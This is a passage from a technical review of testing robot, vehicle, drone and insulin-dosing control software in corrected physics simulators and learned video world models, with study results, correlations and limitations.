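The researchers measured errors with the Huber loss, which grows with the square of small errors but only in proportion to large ones. When the best dispatcher replaced a weaker one in the morning rush hour, the new method's loss was 9.62 lower than the 2022 method's. When the dispatcher stayed the same and the traffic changed from lunch to morning, the new method reduced the loss from 109.49 to 103.79. The old system's data made a larger difference than the improvement in method, since using only the new system's data, without transfer, raised the loss by at least 21.32.

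These results suggest that old logs remain useful after a software change, but the method could not replace tests of a new dispatcher because it needs data from the new version before it can predict anything about that version. Like the model in *DreamTest*, the networks also imitate the software under test, so they cannot run new dispatcher code. The waiting times treated as true came from Elevate, the commercial simulator in which Orona tests its dispatchers. The 2023 paper also includes a driving case, but only the traffic changes in it, not the driving software.

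### Redesigning a controller in a corrected simulation

The Lego and elevator experiments used controller versions that already existed. In *A Monte Carlo Approach to Closing the Reality Gap*, Lyons, Finocchiaro and colleagues (2020) developed a new one. They tested a controller in the field, used the logs to correct a simulation, redesigned the controller in that simulation and then tested the new version in the field.

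Their controller steers a small four-wheeled vehicle to three GPS waypoints in an open field. The vehicle has to finish within 39 seconds and come within 2 m of the last waypoint. The original software did well on a flat field in Gazebo, a physics simulator. In the field tests, the researchers put a steep ramp, which the simulation did not include, between two of the waypoints, and the vehicle often failed to meet its requirement.

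Their method leaves the physics simulator in place and overrides it only where it disagrees with the field logs:

1. The software counts how often each state follows another, once in the simulated logs and once in the field logs.
2. It picks a state that occurs in both and generates a pair of runs from it, one from each set of counts.
3. It finds the point where the two runs diverge, meaning that the states are too far apart and have sufficiently different probabilities.
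4. It fits a linear formula to the field data just after that point. The formula predicts the next position, orientation and pitch from the current readings and the commanded speed.
5. Whenever a later simulation comes close to that point, the formula replaces the simulator's result. From there the simulator continues as usual.

The simulated logs yielded 951 transitions between states and the field logs yielded 942, with 882 states in common. From 100 pairs of runs, the software found 15 distinct points of divergence, many of them around the waypoint before the ramp. The original controller did much worse in the corrected simulation than in the flat one, but not as badly as in the field.

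The researchers then changed the code by hand so that it applies more power when the vehicle's pitch exceeds a threshold. In the corrected simulation, the new version's performance came within 25% of the original's on flat ground. On the real vehicle, it also did better than the original had done in the field.

This test needed the corrections because on the flat simulated field, the pitch would never have reached the threshold, and the old and new versions would have behaved identically. But the redesign is a weak test of the method, because the researchers had placed the ramp and could have written the same line of code without a simulation. The experiment also covers only one redesign of one controller, so it shows that the simulation predicted the direction of a change, but not that it could rank several candidates.

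In a preliminary example, a learning algorithm redesigned the controller. A simulated robot travelled back and forth along a track, and a second simulation with patches of difficult ground stood in for the real environment. Logs from 1,000 missions produced 23 corrections to the original simulation. The algorithm then learned new speeds in the corrected simulation and improved performance there by about 25%. In the simulation with difficult ground, the new version did better than the old one and almost as well as the old one had done on easy ground. The corrected simulation was useful for improving a controller here too, although the original simulation lacked only the difficult patches.

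Lyons and colleagues say the corrected field simulation is mild because each correction applies only in a small region. They consider this mildness an advantage during development, because a series of small obstacles is easier to learn from than one large one. In a release test, however, a version could pass in the simulation and still fail on the real ramp.

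## Evidence from robot arms tested in predicted video

Each controller on the Lego vehicle took in a single number, but many robot arms run on learned policies that take in camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the banana into the basket", and output the next movement of the arm and gripper. An environment model for such a policy has to predict images, so developers build it from a video generator. Several groups have run policies in predicted video and compared the results with tests on real robots.

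### A closed loop made of images

Jeon, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *RoboWorld*, start each simulated run from real photographs of a scene, taken by two fixed cameras and one on the robot's wrist. The run then repeats three steps:

1. The policy computes an action from the latest images.
2. The video model predicts the next images from this action and the recent images.
3. The policy receives the predicted images in place of real ones.

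The run ends after 30 simulated seconds. The loop is the same as in the lane-keeping test, except that s_t is now a set of images. The policy's own code runs unchanged. Because the model accepts only gripper positions, Jeon and colleagues added a small adapter for policies that output joint speeds, which converts the speeds into positions. Any error in the adapter would count against the policy.

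Predicted video contains only pixels, so a person or a vision-language model (a model that answers questions about images) has to watch it and judge whether the robot completed the task. Lane-keeping tests don't need this judgment, because an engineer can compute from a log of distances whether the vehicle stayed in its lane.

The video model starts each new image as random noise and removes the noise in several steps, guided by the earlier images and the action. Many models need 50 steps per prediction, which makes them slow. Jeon and colleagues trained theirs to use four. It produces 15 images per second, about 2.7 times as many as Bardhan and colleagues' robot-arm model does with four steps. Jeon and colleagues ran eight policies for a total of 4,186 runs, which took 100 hours on the H100, a data-centre processor. These runs represent about 35 hours of robot time, so the simulation was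 slower than a real robot. But it can run on many processors at once, and nobody has to put the objects back after each attempt. Ma and colleagues cite a real-robot evaluation in which 2,500 runs took 100 hours of human work.

Like Bardhan and colleagues, Jeon and colleagues train their model on its own imperfect images, but they mix in recorded images. Without the recorded images, the model would often train on a recorded action paired with a scene in which the robot never took that action, which weakens the link between action and outcome.

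That link also depends on how the action enters the model. Ma and colleagues compared four versions of one video generator and measured, on a scale from 0 to 1, how closely the arm's path in the generated video followed the recorded path. A version that received no actions scored 0.158. A version using cross-attention, a common method in which the network looks up the action while it processes the image, scored 0.162. The best version, which received the planned gripper position as a picture aligned pixel by pixel with the camera image, scored 0.353. A model whose output barely depends on the actions is useless for comparing two versions of a policy, even if its video is convincing.

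### Thousands of hours of training data

These models are all trained on far more than a few logs. *DreamTrue* used 2,232 hours of robot recordings, Ma and colleagues used about 12,980 hours of video for their model GigaWorld-1, and *PrimeSim* used 30,110 hours from 22 kinds of robot. By comparison, the 20 training logs for one of ENVI's lane-keeping models total less than two minutes. Most of the robot models also start from a general video generator already trained on a huge collection of other video.

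Some of this training material shows human hands instead of robots. In *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations*, Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained their model, HF-WM, on about 45,000 recordings of robot arms and 83,000 of human hands. To make the two comparable, they drew the movements of both as a simple skeleton in the image. Adding the human recordings considerably reduced the errors in the predicted images.

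A smaller dataset can be enough for a narrower model. Wang, Syed and colleagues (2026), in *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation*, call their dataset moderate in size, though they used a script to generate 10,000 episodes for their one task in a physics simulator. Their model runs at 15 images per second on a single consumer graphics card and stays stable for more than ten minutes.

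Adapting a large trained model to another robot may take little data. *PrimeSim* tested this on a single arm, a two-armed robot and a handheld gripper, none of which were in its training data. After 100 to 200 training steps, each on one short clip, the arm in the predicted video followed the commanded movements. The general video generator that *PrimeSim* started from still did not follow them after 2,000 steps. If each clip had 33 images at ten per second, 200 clips would amount to at most 11 minutes of video. This is encouraging for an engineer with few logs, but it shows only that the video follows the actions, not that an adapted model gives correct pass rates.

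The large collections also make it normal to reuse a model to test policies that did not supply its training data. Jeon and colleagues trained on a public dataset called DROID and then tested policies whose runs were not in it. GigaWorld-1 is a less clear case, because its training data includes runs by several checkpoints of one family of policies. Ma and colleagues kept the test episodes out of the training data, but it may have included other episodes from the same checkpoints.

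### Which of the studies are closed-loop tests

The studies differ in where the true results came from and in whether the policy reacted to the predicted images.

| Study | Policies | Source of true results | Policy reacts to predicted images | Reported agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jeon and colleagues | 8 | Real robots | Yes | r = 0.989 |
| Wang and colleagues | Several, at different stages of training | Real robots | Yes | Strong correlation |
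| Ma and colleagues | Several checkpoints, 4 tasks | Real robots | Yes | Less overestimation than rival models |
| Tu and colleagues | 6 | Real robots | No | r = 0.983 |
| *PrimeSim* | Several | Physics simulator | Yes | r = 0.99 |
| *DreamTrue* | 4 | Physics simulator | No | r = 0.964 |

Tu and colleagues and *DreamTrue* both fed the model actions that a policy had taken in an earlier run, so their tests were not closed-loop. To test a new version this way, an engineer must first run it on the robot, and by then the result is known. Recorded actions also contain clues to the outcome. If a gripper misses a cup, the policy usually reaches for it again, so a second reach suggests that the first one failed. Recorded actions can also be a handicap. If the model wrongly predicts that the cup slips, the recorded arm carries on as though it were holding the cup, while a policy reacting to the predicted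 video could try again. Such studies are still useful for checking whether the model predicts the right outcome for given actions.

A physics simulator makes the comparison easier to control because the researchers can repeat exactly the same scene. The simulator is also easier for a learned model to imitate than reality, especially if the training data includes recordings from that simulator, as it did for *DreamTrue*.

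### Results against real robots

Jeon and colleagues compared their model with RoboArena, a public leaderboard of policies tested on real robots in many places. They ran the eight policies whose code was public in the model, starting from the first images of the RoboArena episodes, and had the vision-language model GPT-4o score each run from 0 to 5 for progress on the task. Each policy had more than 500 runs on average. The correlation with the leaderboard was 0.989 for the scores and 0.970 for the ranks. With eight policies, the rank correlation would be 0.970 if one neighbouring pair were reversed and another tied.

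The 95% interval for a correlation of 0.989 across eight policies runs from 0.94 to almost 1, by the approximation used earlier for small samples. This is strong evidence that a video model can rank a varied group of policies roughly correctly without logs from those policies. But the comparison is between a progress score and a leaderboard, so it doesn't show whether the model would predict any policy's success rate correctly.

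The researchers also used image editing to move the starting scenes to places such as an aircraft cabin, a mine tunnel and an underwater station. In 746 such scenes, the correlation with the leaderboard was still 0.970. Jeon and colleagues suggest that developers could test policies this way before sending robots to dangerous places. But the leaderboard results come from ordinary rooms, and no robot performed the tasks in a mine. If mud or poor light would change which policy works best, a high correlation with results from ordinary rooms would suggest that the model had missed that change.

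Tu and colleagues compared predicted success rates with real ones. They selected six policies from the RoboArena leaderboard and 90 real sessions for each, gave HF-WM the first image and the recorded actions of each session, and had GPT-5 judge whether the predicted video showed a success. The predicted and real success rates differed by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or about two sessions out of 90. Their correlation was 0.983, with a 95% interval from about 0.84 to almost 1. A small difference in totals can hide errors in single sessions, because wrongly predicted successes and wrongly predicted failures cancel out.

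Wang and colleagues tested policies on a two-armed robot in six tasks, including grasping a mug, routing a rope and sweeping a pile of small objects. Rope and loose piles are hard to simulate with hand-built physics, so a learned model would be particularly useful for these tasks. In the simulated tests, the policies reacted to the predicted images. Wang and colleagues describe the correlation between simulated and real performance across tasks and training checkpoints as strong. Because it includes checkpoints, the study comes closer than most to testing successive versions of control software.

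Robot developers have also begun to use video models to evaluate their own policies. Google DeepMind's robotics team tested its Gemini Robotics policies in a simulator based on the company's video generator Veo, including in unusual scenes chosen to assess safety. Wang and colleagues note that such systems are often closed, which makes them hard for other laboratories to use. GigaAI uses its GigaWorld-1 model in its internal policy evaluations. Ma and colleagues say that the model already provides meaningful support there, but they give no figures for how often its evaluations were correct.

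### Successes that never happened

The most serious known fault of these models is that they show a robot succeeding when the real one fails. For example, the gripper may close beside a cup, but the predicted video still shows the cup rising with it.

*DreamTrue* counted such cases with four policies on three two-armed tasks: hitting a block with a hammer, passing a block from one hand to the other, and placing a pair of shoes. Each policy ran 60 times in a physics simulator. Of the 240 episodes, 96 succeeded and 144 failed. Two video models then predicted video from the recorded actions, and people judged the results without knowing which model or policy they were watching.

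| | Ctrl-World | DreamTrue |
|---|---|---|
| Failures shown as successes (of 144) | 26 | 12 |
| Successes shown as failures (of 96) | 13 | 11 |
| Wrong verdicts (of 240) | 39 | 23 |
| Average overestimate of success (points) | 5.4 | 0.4 |
| Average size of the error in a success rate (points) | 12.9 | 7.1 |

Ctrl-World, an earlier model, showed 18% of the failed episodes as successes, compared with 8% for DreamTrue. DreamTrue's average overestimate is close to zero mainly because the failures it showed as successes and the successes it showed as failures almost cancel out, but it was still wrong about nearly one episode in ten. Its average error of 7.1 percentage points was measured over groups of ten episodes with the same policy, task and setting, so it equals less than one episode per group.

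Ma and colleagues found the same optimism when they compared closed-loop tests with real robot results on tasks that included folding paper boxes and pouring fries into a takeaway box. Three models from a public competition often overestimated how well the policies did, because their videos looked plausible even when the actions were poor. GigaWorld-1's estimates were closer to the real success rates, but Ma and colleagues still list optimism about failed contact as a problem for future work.

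The likely cause is the training data. People record robot demonstrations to teach policies how to do a task, so they keep the successful attempts. A model trained on them has many examples of a gripper closing near a cup, and in almost all of them the cup then rises. It has few examples of failed grasps, which are the events a tester needs to find.

Tu and colleagues measured the effect on 100 successful recordings and 100 failed ones. They used a separate network to estimate the robot's actions from each generated video and compared the estimates with the actions the model had received. For OSCAR, the model closest to HF-WM in action accuracy, the error was 0.445 on successes and 0.712 on failures. This suggests that OSCAR's videos of failed attempts showed the arm moving as it would in a successful one. Some of the difference may be due to the data sources, because the successes came from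 a public dataset and the failures from separate robot runs.

The written instruction can make the problem worse. Tu and colleagues noticed that a model sometimes follows the text instead of the actions. If the text is "put the cup on the plate", the model may show the cup arriving there no matter where the gripper goes. They therefore gave HF-WM the same sentence for every robot recording, "A robot performs a manipulation task."

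### Teaching a model to fail

The obvious remedy is to record failures. Ma and colleagues built their benchmark from about equal amounts of human demonstrations and policy runs, and the policy runs include both successes and failures. These recordings show what really happened, but each one requires time on a robot.

Tu and colleagues instead create failures from successful recordings:

1. The software changes the recorded actions, for example by opening the gripper too early or shifting the arm to one side.
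2. The model generates four alternative videos for the changed actions. No real video exists to compare them with.
3. One network scores how well the arm in each video follows the changed actions.
4. A vision-language model answers eight yes-or-no questions about physical plausibility, such as whether an object floats without support.
5. The software adjusts the model towards the better-scoring videos.

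Both scores are necessary. With only the plausibility score, the model tended to produce movements that contradicted the actions, or scenes in which almost nothing moved, since a motionless scene breaks no physical law. With only the action score, the arm moved correctly but the objects sometimes behaved impossibly.

This extra training reduced HF-WM's action error from 0.376 to 0.336 on failures and from 0.334 to 0.328 on successes, which removed most of the difference between the two. The same training without changed actions left the error on failures at 0.374, which indicates that the artificial failures were responsible for the improvement. In one example, a cup that had stayed in the air after the gripper opened now fell. Tu and colleagues did not compare the success rates of policies before and after the training, so it is unclear how much the training affected the 2.4-point error.

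*DreamTrue* uses a similar method but bases the scores on human judgment. Annotators marked faults in generated videos, such as objects that vanished or moved without contact, and a vision-language model learned to predict their marks. The researchers then generated videos for 160 changed action sequences, and three people inspected each video without knowing which model had made it. After the extra training, the share of videos with faulty interactions between the robot and objects fell from 48.1% to 6.3%.

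This is a large improvement, but a plausible video can still show the wrong outcome. If a gripper holds a cup by its rim, the cup might stay or slip, and a video of either would look plausible. Friction determines which happens on the real robot, and a plausibility score doesn't measure friction. *DreamTrue* also did not test how accurately its model evaluated policies before the extra training. The fall from 12.9 to 7.1 points is therefore relative to Ctrl-World, which differs in both its underlying video generator and its training.

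*PrimeSim* included changed action sequences in its training data for a benchmark called WorldSimProbe. One part of the benchmark moves the gripper without touching anything and checks that no object reacts. *PrimeSim* scored 85.7 on this part, and the best of five other models scored 77.5. Another part checks whether objects respond correctly to pushing, pulling, rotating, shaking and dropping. *PrimeSim* scored 37.1 on it, and the others scored between 22 and 25. These models were therefore better at predicting that an untouched object won't react than at predicting what a touched one will do.

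### What makes a video model a good evaluator

Ma and colleagues looked for properties that predict whether a model reproduces real outcomes. They used videos from more than 100 teams in a competition, and people scored each complete run on the following scale:

| Score | Outcome compared with the real run | Video |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Same | Accurate |
| 2 | Same | Visibly flawed |
| 1 | Different | Stable |
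| 0 | Different | Badly distorted |

The 324,000 simulated runs in the paper's headline are short segments. A complete run has 20 to 30 segments, so they amount to about 11,000 to 16,000 complete runs.

Of the automatic measures, how well the robot and objects kept their appearance throughout the video best predicted a model's score, with a correlation of 0.88. Background steadiness had a correlation of −0.45, so models with steadier backgrounds tended to be worse evaluators. A video in which nothing moves has a perfectly steady background, whatever the policy does. The positive correlations are partly built in, because good-looking video raises the score by definition. Ma and colleagues conclude that faithful response to actions over a long run matters more than realism in single images. The negative correlation for the background supports this conclusion better than the positive correlations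 do.

Larger video generators did not always produce better video. Among generators trained on the same data, one with 22 billion parameters scored 0.578 on an average of six measures of video quality, while one with 2 billion that had previously learned from robot and driving videos scored 0.612. A model that keeps the first image and a selection of other past images stayed much closer to the real video over 40 seconds than the same model without this memory. It is also less likely to drop an object from the video after the arm has temporarily hidden it.

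Their advice on training data is less convincing. They report that adding general videos of physical events to their own robot recordings gave the best result, raising the average over seven measures from 0.565 to 0.614. Most of the gain came from the measure of colour and texture stability, which their analysis identifies as misleading. On the six measures in their final comparison, the average falls slightly, from 0.619 to 0.612. Adding recordings of other robots lowers it further, to 0.589. The test scenes resembled their own recordings, so broader data may still help in unfamiliar scenes, but this experiment doesn't show that.

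GigaWorld-1 scores 14.9% higher on these six measures than the best general-purpose generator. None of the six compares a policy's success in the model with its success on a robot, although Ma and colleagues present the higher score as better alignment with real evaluation.

### Errors made by the judge

The judge who watches the video can also cause a wrong verdict. Suppose a policy picks up the right object, which then vanishes because of a fault in the video model. A judge who can only answer yes or no has to record a failure, although the policy did nothing wrong. Jeon and colleagues therefore use GPT-4o to give partial credit for progress. It checks the wrist camera's images for video model faults, which are most common there, and assesses progress from the fixed cameras. The rank correlation with the leaderboard was 0.970 with partial credit and 0.922 with yes-or-no verdicts. For eight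 policies, that is a difference of about two swaps between neighbours in the ranking. Partial credit is useful for ranking policies, but it cannot replace a pass rate when the robot is required to finish the job.

Ma and colleagues trained a vision-language model to apply their scale from 0 to 3. On more than 5,000 videos, its score matched the human score exactly in 87.8% of cases and was at most one level off in 99.2%. However, the outcome changes between levels 1 and 2, so a score that is one level off may be wrong about whether the model predicted the right result. An untrained vision-language model also rated how realistically robots and objects interacted, but its ratings did not agree with the human scores (correlation −0.11).

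People also disagree about generated video. When *DreamTrue*'s three annotators looked for any kind of fault, two of them agreed about 90% of the time. An engineer can measure a judge's errors separately from the model's by showing the judge videos of real runs with known outcomes.

### Small differences between successive versions

A developer who has changed one part of a policy usually wants to know whether the new version is slightly better or worse than the last. High correlations across unrelated policies say little about this. If a model's errors are unrelated to the true success rates, the correlation is approximately

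r = σ_R / √(σ_R² + σ_e²)

where σ_R is the standard deviation of the true success rates across the tested policies and σ_e that of the model's errors. With a spread of 25 points among the policies and errors of 5 points, r is 0.98. If the same model tests successive versions whose true rates have a spread of only 3 points, r drops to 0.51, although the model is no less accurate than before.

Two of Tu and colleagues' six policies differed by a single success in 90 real sessions, and HF-WM predicted a tie. This barely counts as an error, because 90 sessions are far too few to establish which policy is better. An engineer comparing two versions with success rates of 80% and 84% would need about 700 independent runs of each to measure the difference to within 4 points. A video model can supply that many, but checking its result would take the same number of runs on a real robot.

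HF-WM's average error of 2.4 points gives a rough idea of the risk. If its errors for two versions were independent and normally distributed, their difference would have a standard deviation of about 4.3 points. The model would then rank versions with true success rates of 80% and 84% in the wrong order about one time in six, and running more simulations would not reduce that chance. The errors could be larger in a closed loop.

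Successive versions may be easier to compare than this suggests, since they often fail in similar ways and shared errors cancel out. But the comparison can mislead if a change alters how the policy fails. Suppose the old version succeeds in 84% of real runs and usually fails by missing the object completely, and the model shows 10% of its failures as successes. The new version succeeds in 80%, but it fails by gripping objects too close to the edge, and the model shows 30% of these failures as successes. The simulated success rates are then 84 + 1.6 = 85.6% for the old version and 80 + 6 = 86% for the new one, so the worse version appears slightly better.

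A model must also respond correctly to small changes in the actions. WorldSimProbe tests this by altering actions slightly or strongly and comparing the resulting movement with the movement in a physics simulator. This test is the only one of the benchmark's five parts in which *PrimeSim* was not the best model, scoring 70.2 against 77.0 for LingBot-VA. Yet *PrimeSim* reports a correlation of 0.99 between success rates in its model and in a physics simulator.

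## Evidence from vehicles, drones and insulin dosing

Engineers who test cars, drones and insulin pumps can describe much of the environment with equations, so they often fit only the unknown part to data, whereas a video model of a robot arm has to learn almost everything from recordings. They rebuild a recorded run in the model and replay it with a change, usually to the surroundings, such as a new obstacle or thicker fog. Fewer studies change the controller, and very few compare the result with a real test of the changed controller.

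### A drone flight rebuilt in a physics simulator

*Simulation-based Test Case Generation for Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (Khatiri, Panichella and Tonella, 2023) describes SURREAL, a tool that adjusts a physics simulator until it reproduces a logged flight. The controller is PX4, an open-source autopilot, and its code runs unchanged in the simulator, Gazebo. In the real flight, a four-rotor drone climbed to 3 m in an empty car park, flew towards a point about 20 m away and landed. A cargo container stood in the middle of the route.

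SURREAL fits only the obstacle, which it represents as a box. The drone's weight, motors, sensors and flight physics stay as Gazebo defines them. The search works as follows:

1. The software places a 3 m cube near the direct route.
2. It changes one property of the box at a time (position, size or angle), trying a step in each direction.
3. For each change, it simulates the flight five times, averages the five paths and computes their DTW distance from the real path.
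4. It keeps a change that reduces the distance. If both directions make it worse, it halves the step and tries again.

For one starting position, the DTW distance fell from 383.5 to 63.2 on average, and for another it fell from 116.1 to 59.1. These figures are sums over many points, so they are hard to interpret on their own. Khatiri and colleagues also report the Fréchet distance, which is the largest gap between the two paths when their points are matched in order. It fell to 1.14 m for the first position and 1.05 m for the second.

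Repeated simulations of the same flight had an average DTW distance of 58.5 from each other, so the search came about as close to the real path as the simulator's randomness allows. One real flight cannot show whether real flights vary as much. An error of about a metre also matters for the safety test that follows, in which Khatiri and colleagues call a flight unsafe if the drone comes within 1.5 m of an obstacle. If the real path can be 1.1 m from the simulated one, the simulated drone must stay at least 2.6 m from every obstacle before an engineer can conclude that the real flight is safe.

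Unlike a learned model such as ENVI, SURREAL adjusts only a handful of numbers, all describing the box, and the effect of the motors is built in, so the fit cannot reverse it. A single log was therefore enough. But if the simulated drone is too heavy or its motors are too strong, the search compensates by choosing the wrong box.

The ten searches ended with different boxes. In the one that Khatiri and colleagues describe in detail, the software moved the cube by 2 m, turned it by 30° and made it 2.8 m taller. The resulting box was 5.8 m high, while the real obstacle was a container 2.5 m high and 12 m long, yet the simulated path was within 75 cm of the real one. They conclude that the exact obstacle does not matter for testing the drone in the same manner. This holds for the autopilot version that produced the log, but a new version that climbs over obstacles would clear the container easily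 and might hit the simulated box.

The search for failures started from a simulated flight rather than the rebuilt real one. The drone flew around a box 20 m high, and SURREAL moved a second box of the same size until the flight became dangerous. All ten searches found a position that caused crashes. On average, the drone crashed in 25% of simulated flights with the second box in these positions and came within 1.5 m of a box in 84%. When the boxes stood closer together, the drone reliably flew around both, so a gap is dangerous when it leaves the drone's choice of route uncertain.

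Khatiri and colleagues report no real flight between two such obstacles. One flight would be too few to test for crashes, since at a true crash rate of 25%, an engineer needs 11 flights for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. They also used the same autopilot throughout, so the experiment shows how to find hard tests for an existing controller but not how well the simulator would compare two versions.

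### Cars with a learned or a real response

Zhang and colleagues' model of a one-tenth-scale car also keeps much of the physics fixed. Its position (x, y) and heading θ follow from the geometry of the car:

x_(t+1) = x_t + Δ · v_t · cos θ_t

y_(t+1) = y_t + Δ · v_t · sin θ_t

θ_(t+1) = θ_t + (Δ/l) · v_t · tan δ_t

where v is the speed, δ the steering angle, l the distance between the axles and Δ the time step. The recurrent network predicts only v, from recent speeds and speed commands. The simpler model that Zhang and colleagues compared it with uses the same geometry and computes the speed from a formula.

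This explains why both models matched the real car's path but only the network matched its speed well. The path controller keeps steering towards points on a prescribed track, so any car with roughly the right geometry ends up on that track. A plot of the path also doesn't show when the car reached each point. Whether the car stops in time for a pedestrian depends on its speed, which Zhang and colleagues plot without giving an error figure.

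The training data came from a student course in fast driving, with speeds of up to 4 m/s. The comparison used a controller that follows a track and stops for virtual traffic lights and pedestrians, so the network was probably used with a controller that had not produced its training data. However, Zhang and colleagues did not set out to test reuse and did not compare two versions of the controller.

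A full-sized car can replace the model of the vehicle. Beck, Huff and Chakraborty (2024), in *Diagnosing and Predicting Autonomous Vehicle Operational Safety Using Multiple Simulation Modalities*, put a Toyota RAV4 on a dynamometer, a set of rollers that lets the wheels turn while the car stays in place. The controller was openpilot, comma.ai's open-source driver-assistance program. It received images from the CARLA simulator and sent commands to the real car, whose measured wheel speeds and steering moved a virtual car in CARLA. For comparison, the researchers ran the same tests entirely in software, with CARLA's physics in place of the real car.

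In one test, the car accelerated to 30 mph and had to stop for a stationary vehicle. Many runs with the real car ended in a collision or near-collision, while the software-only runs showed little sign of danger. CARLA's simulated car responded more sharply to commands than the Toyota did, even though the researchers had adjusted its weight and steering ratio. A fitted model of the car's response, like Zhang and colleagues' speed model, is meant to remove this kind of error.

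A much simpler simulation predicted the danger better. Beck and colleagues moved the virtual car along paths recorded in earlier runs with the real car, so openpilot had no control over it. They gave openpilot the resulting images and measured how much it overestimated the distance to the vehicle ahead. Across nine combinations of lighting, weather and type of vehicle ahead, the average overestimate had a correlation of −0.90 with the shortest time to collision in the runs with the real car (95% interval roughly −0.59 to −0.98).

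Playback worked here because the differences between the nine conditions came from perception, while the code that turned a distance estimate into braking stayed the same. If a developer changed the braking code, the overestimate would stay the same and the playback would predict no change in danger. Beck and colleagues also used playback to scan 95 levels of fog and estimated that collisions would become imminent above about 60% on CARLA's scale, but they did not run those levels with the real car. The runs with the real car used images from a simulator and had the tyres turning on rollers, so they were not road tests.

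### Driving simulators learned from video

Developers use learned driving simulators both to train policies and to test them. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026), a survey, distinguishes the two uses by function rather than architecture, so the same network could serve either purpose.

The best-documented example used on roads comes from comma.ai. In *Learning to Drive from a World Model*, Goff, Hogan and colleagues (2025) trained a video model on up to 400,000 one-minute recordings of human driving, or about 6,700 hours. A separate vehicle model, which includes effects such as delayed steering and wind, turns the driving policy's commands into a new position. The video model then generates the camera image from that position. Because the two models are separate, engineers can change the vehicle's characteristics without retraining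 the video model.

Goff and colleagues measured image quality and motion separately. For the motion test, they commanded the simulated car to drift half a metre sideways over 25 steps, or five seconds, and estimated from the generated video how far it had moved. On average over 1,500 runs, the car in the video drifted in the right direction but not the full distance. The network used for these estimates has an error of about 16 cm for lane lines in real video, so part of the shortfall may be measurement error.

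For a tester, such a shortfall is more serious than a blurred tree. The faulty new version of the small test vehicle's control software passed in a model that underestimated the effect of steering by an eighth. One possible cause of the video model's shortfall is that it also receives one second of real video from later in the recording. This footage pulls the simulated drive back to where the human driver ended up, which helps teach a policy to recover from mistakes. In a test, however, it could hide a policy's failure to recover on its own.

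Goff and colleagues compared a policy trained only on recorded drives with two trained in simulators. One simulator was the learned video model, and the other used a depth map to shift recorded images to a new viewpoint. They tested all three policies in MetaDrive, a conventional driving simulator, and released two of them to 500 openpilot users for about two months.

| | Recorded drives only | Shifted images | Learned video model |
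|---|---|---|---|
| Lane-centring tests passed | 5 of 24 | 24 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Lane-change tests passed | 8 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| Error on recorded drives | 0.361 | 0.369 | 0.394 |
| Share of road distance with the system on | – | 48.1% | 52.5% |

The policy with the smallest error on recorded drives failed most of the closed-loop tests, as earlier comparisons of open-loop and closed-loop testing would suggest. The road figures show that people found both released policies usable, but not how well any simulator predicts road performance. The two released policies performed almost equally in MetaDrive, and the policy that clearly failed there was not driven on the road in this comparison. How long drivers leave the system on also depends on their routes and habits.

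The study provides indirect support for the video model. A policy that learned to steer in it could steer real cars, so the model must get the effect of steering at least roughly right. The policy that practised on shifted images shows why this inference has limits. The image faults in that simulator grew with the car's distance from the recorded path, and policies learned to use the faults as a cue for steering back. A policy that responds to such cues would look better in a test than it is. Goff and colleagues reduced the problem by limiting the output of the policy's image network to about 700 bits of information.

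Newer work often has the same gap between simulation and road. *Long-Horizon Consistent and Interaction-Aware World Models for Multi-Style End-to-End Driving* (2026) trains a policy called Crisp-Drive for 100,000 three-second episodes in a learned model, then trains it further in CARLA. The paper measures the policy's closed-loop performance in CARLA and also runs it on a small real vehicle. It uses its real driving video only to check the model's predictions in open loop, so it compares the predicted video with reality but not the test results.

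### Replaying a patient's day with different insulin

People with type 1 diabetes produce almost no insulin, so they inject it or wear a pump. In a closed-loop test of an insulin pump, the dosing software is the controller, the patient's body is the environment, and a sensor under the skin supplies glucose readings. Patients receive a steady background dose, called basal insulin, and extra doses, called boluses, for meals or to correct high glucose. The usual target range for glucose is 70 to 180 mg/dl.

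A real patient lives through each day only once, so there is no record of what a different dose would have done. Replay methods fit a model to the recorded day and run the same day again with other doses. Vettoretti (2017), in *Type 1 diabetes patient decision-making modeling for the in silico assessment*, examines one such approach, the net effect method, which Patek and colleagues introduced in 2016. It uses a linear model,

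y = Θu + Ωω

where y is the glucose trace and u the insulin doses, both measured as deviations from the patient's usual values. The matrices Θ and Ω come from a standard model of the body. The remaining term, ω, is the "net effect", a single signal that stands for meals, exercise and everything else the model leaves out. The software computes the ω that makes the model reproduce the recorded trace. To replay the day with new doses u′, it keeps ω and computes y′ = Θu′ + Ωω. Subtracting the first equation from the second gives

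y′ − y = Θ(u′ − u)

so the net effect cancels out. The predicted result of changing the dose depends only on Θ, while ω absorbs whatever Θ gets wrong about the recorded day. A close match with the recorded trace is therefore no evidence that the replay is right. Ten of the model's thirteen parameters are population averages, and general formulas supply two of the other three from a blood test and the patient's daily insulin.

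Vettoretti concludes that the replay method is valid only for small adjustments of basal insulin. The tests used simulated patients in the UVA/Padova simulator, a detailed physiological model in which the true result of any dose is known. The method gave good predictions for 10% changes in basal insulin, but for 50% changes it overestimated the time that patients spent with glucose too low or too high. It was also unreliable for boluses. It underestimated how much an engineer would have to reduce a bolus to prevent low glucose, so a patient who took the suggested dose would still have had too much insulin.

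The method also assumes that ω would have been the same with different doses. Suppose a patient takes too much insulin, feels the symptoms of low glucose and drinks juice. The juice becomes part of ω. If the replay reduces the insulin, the simulated patient still gets the juice, although the real one would have had no reason to drink it. Replaying a driving log has the same problem when the simulated vehicle drives more slowly than the real one did, because the recorded car behind it doesn't brake.

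ReplayBG, a tool from the University of Padova, models more of the physiology. As Prendin and colleagues describe it, it starts from a nonlinear model of how insulin lowers glucose and adds models of how the body absorbs meals and insulin delivered under the skin. It then fits the parameters to one patient's record of meals, insulin and glucose, using a Bayesian method that combines the record with prior knowledge of plausible values. Its developers tested it on 100 virtual patients from the UVA/Padova simulator, with five kinds of change to insulin or meals. The replays were accurate and almost always better than those of an established method.

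This test can miss errors because the two models are related. ReplayBG is built around the "minimal model", a small set of equations for glucose and insulin, and Vettoretti notes that a version of the same model is the core of the UVA/Padova simulator. If real patients differ from those equations, both could be wrong in the same way. The developers also replayed two real cases, but nobody can check the results because the simulated days never happened.

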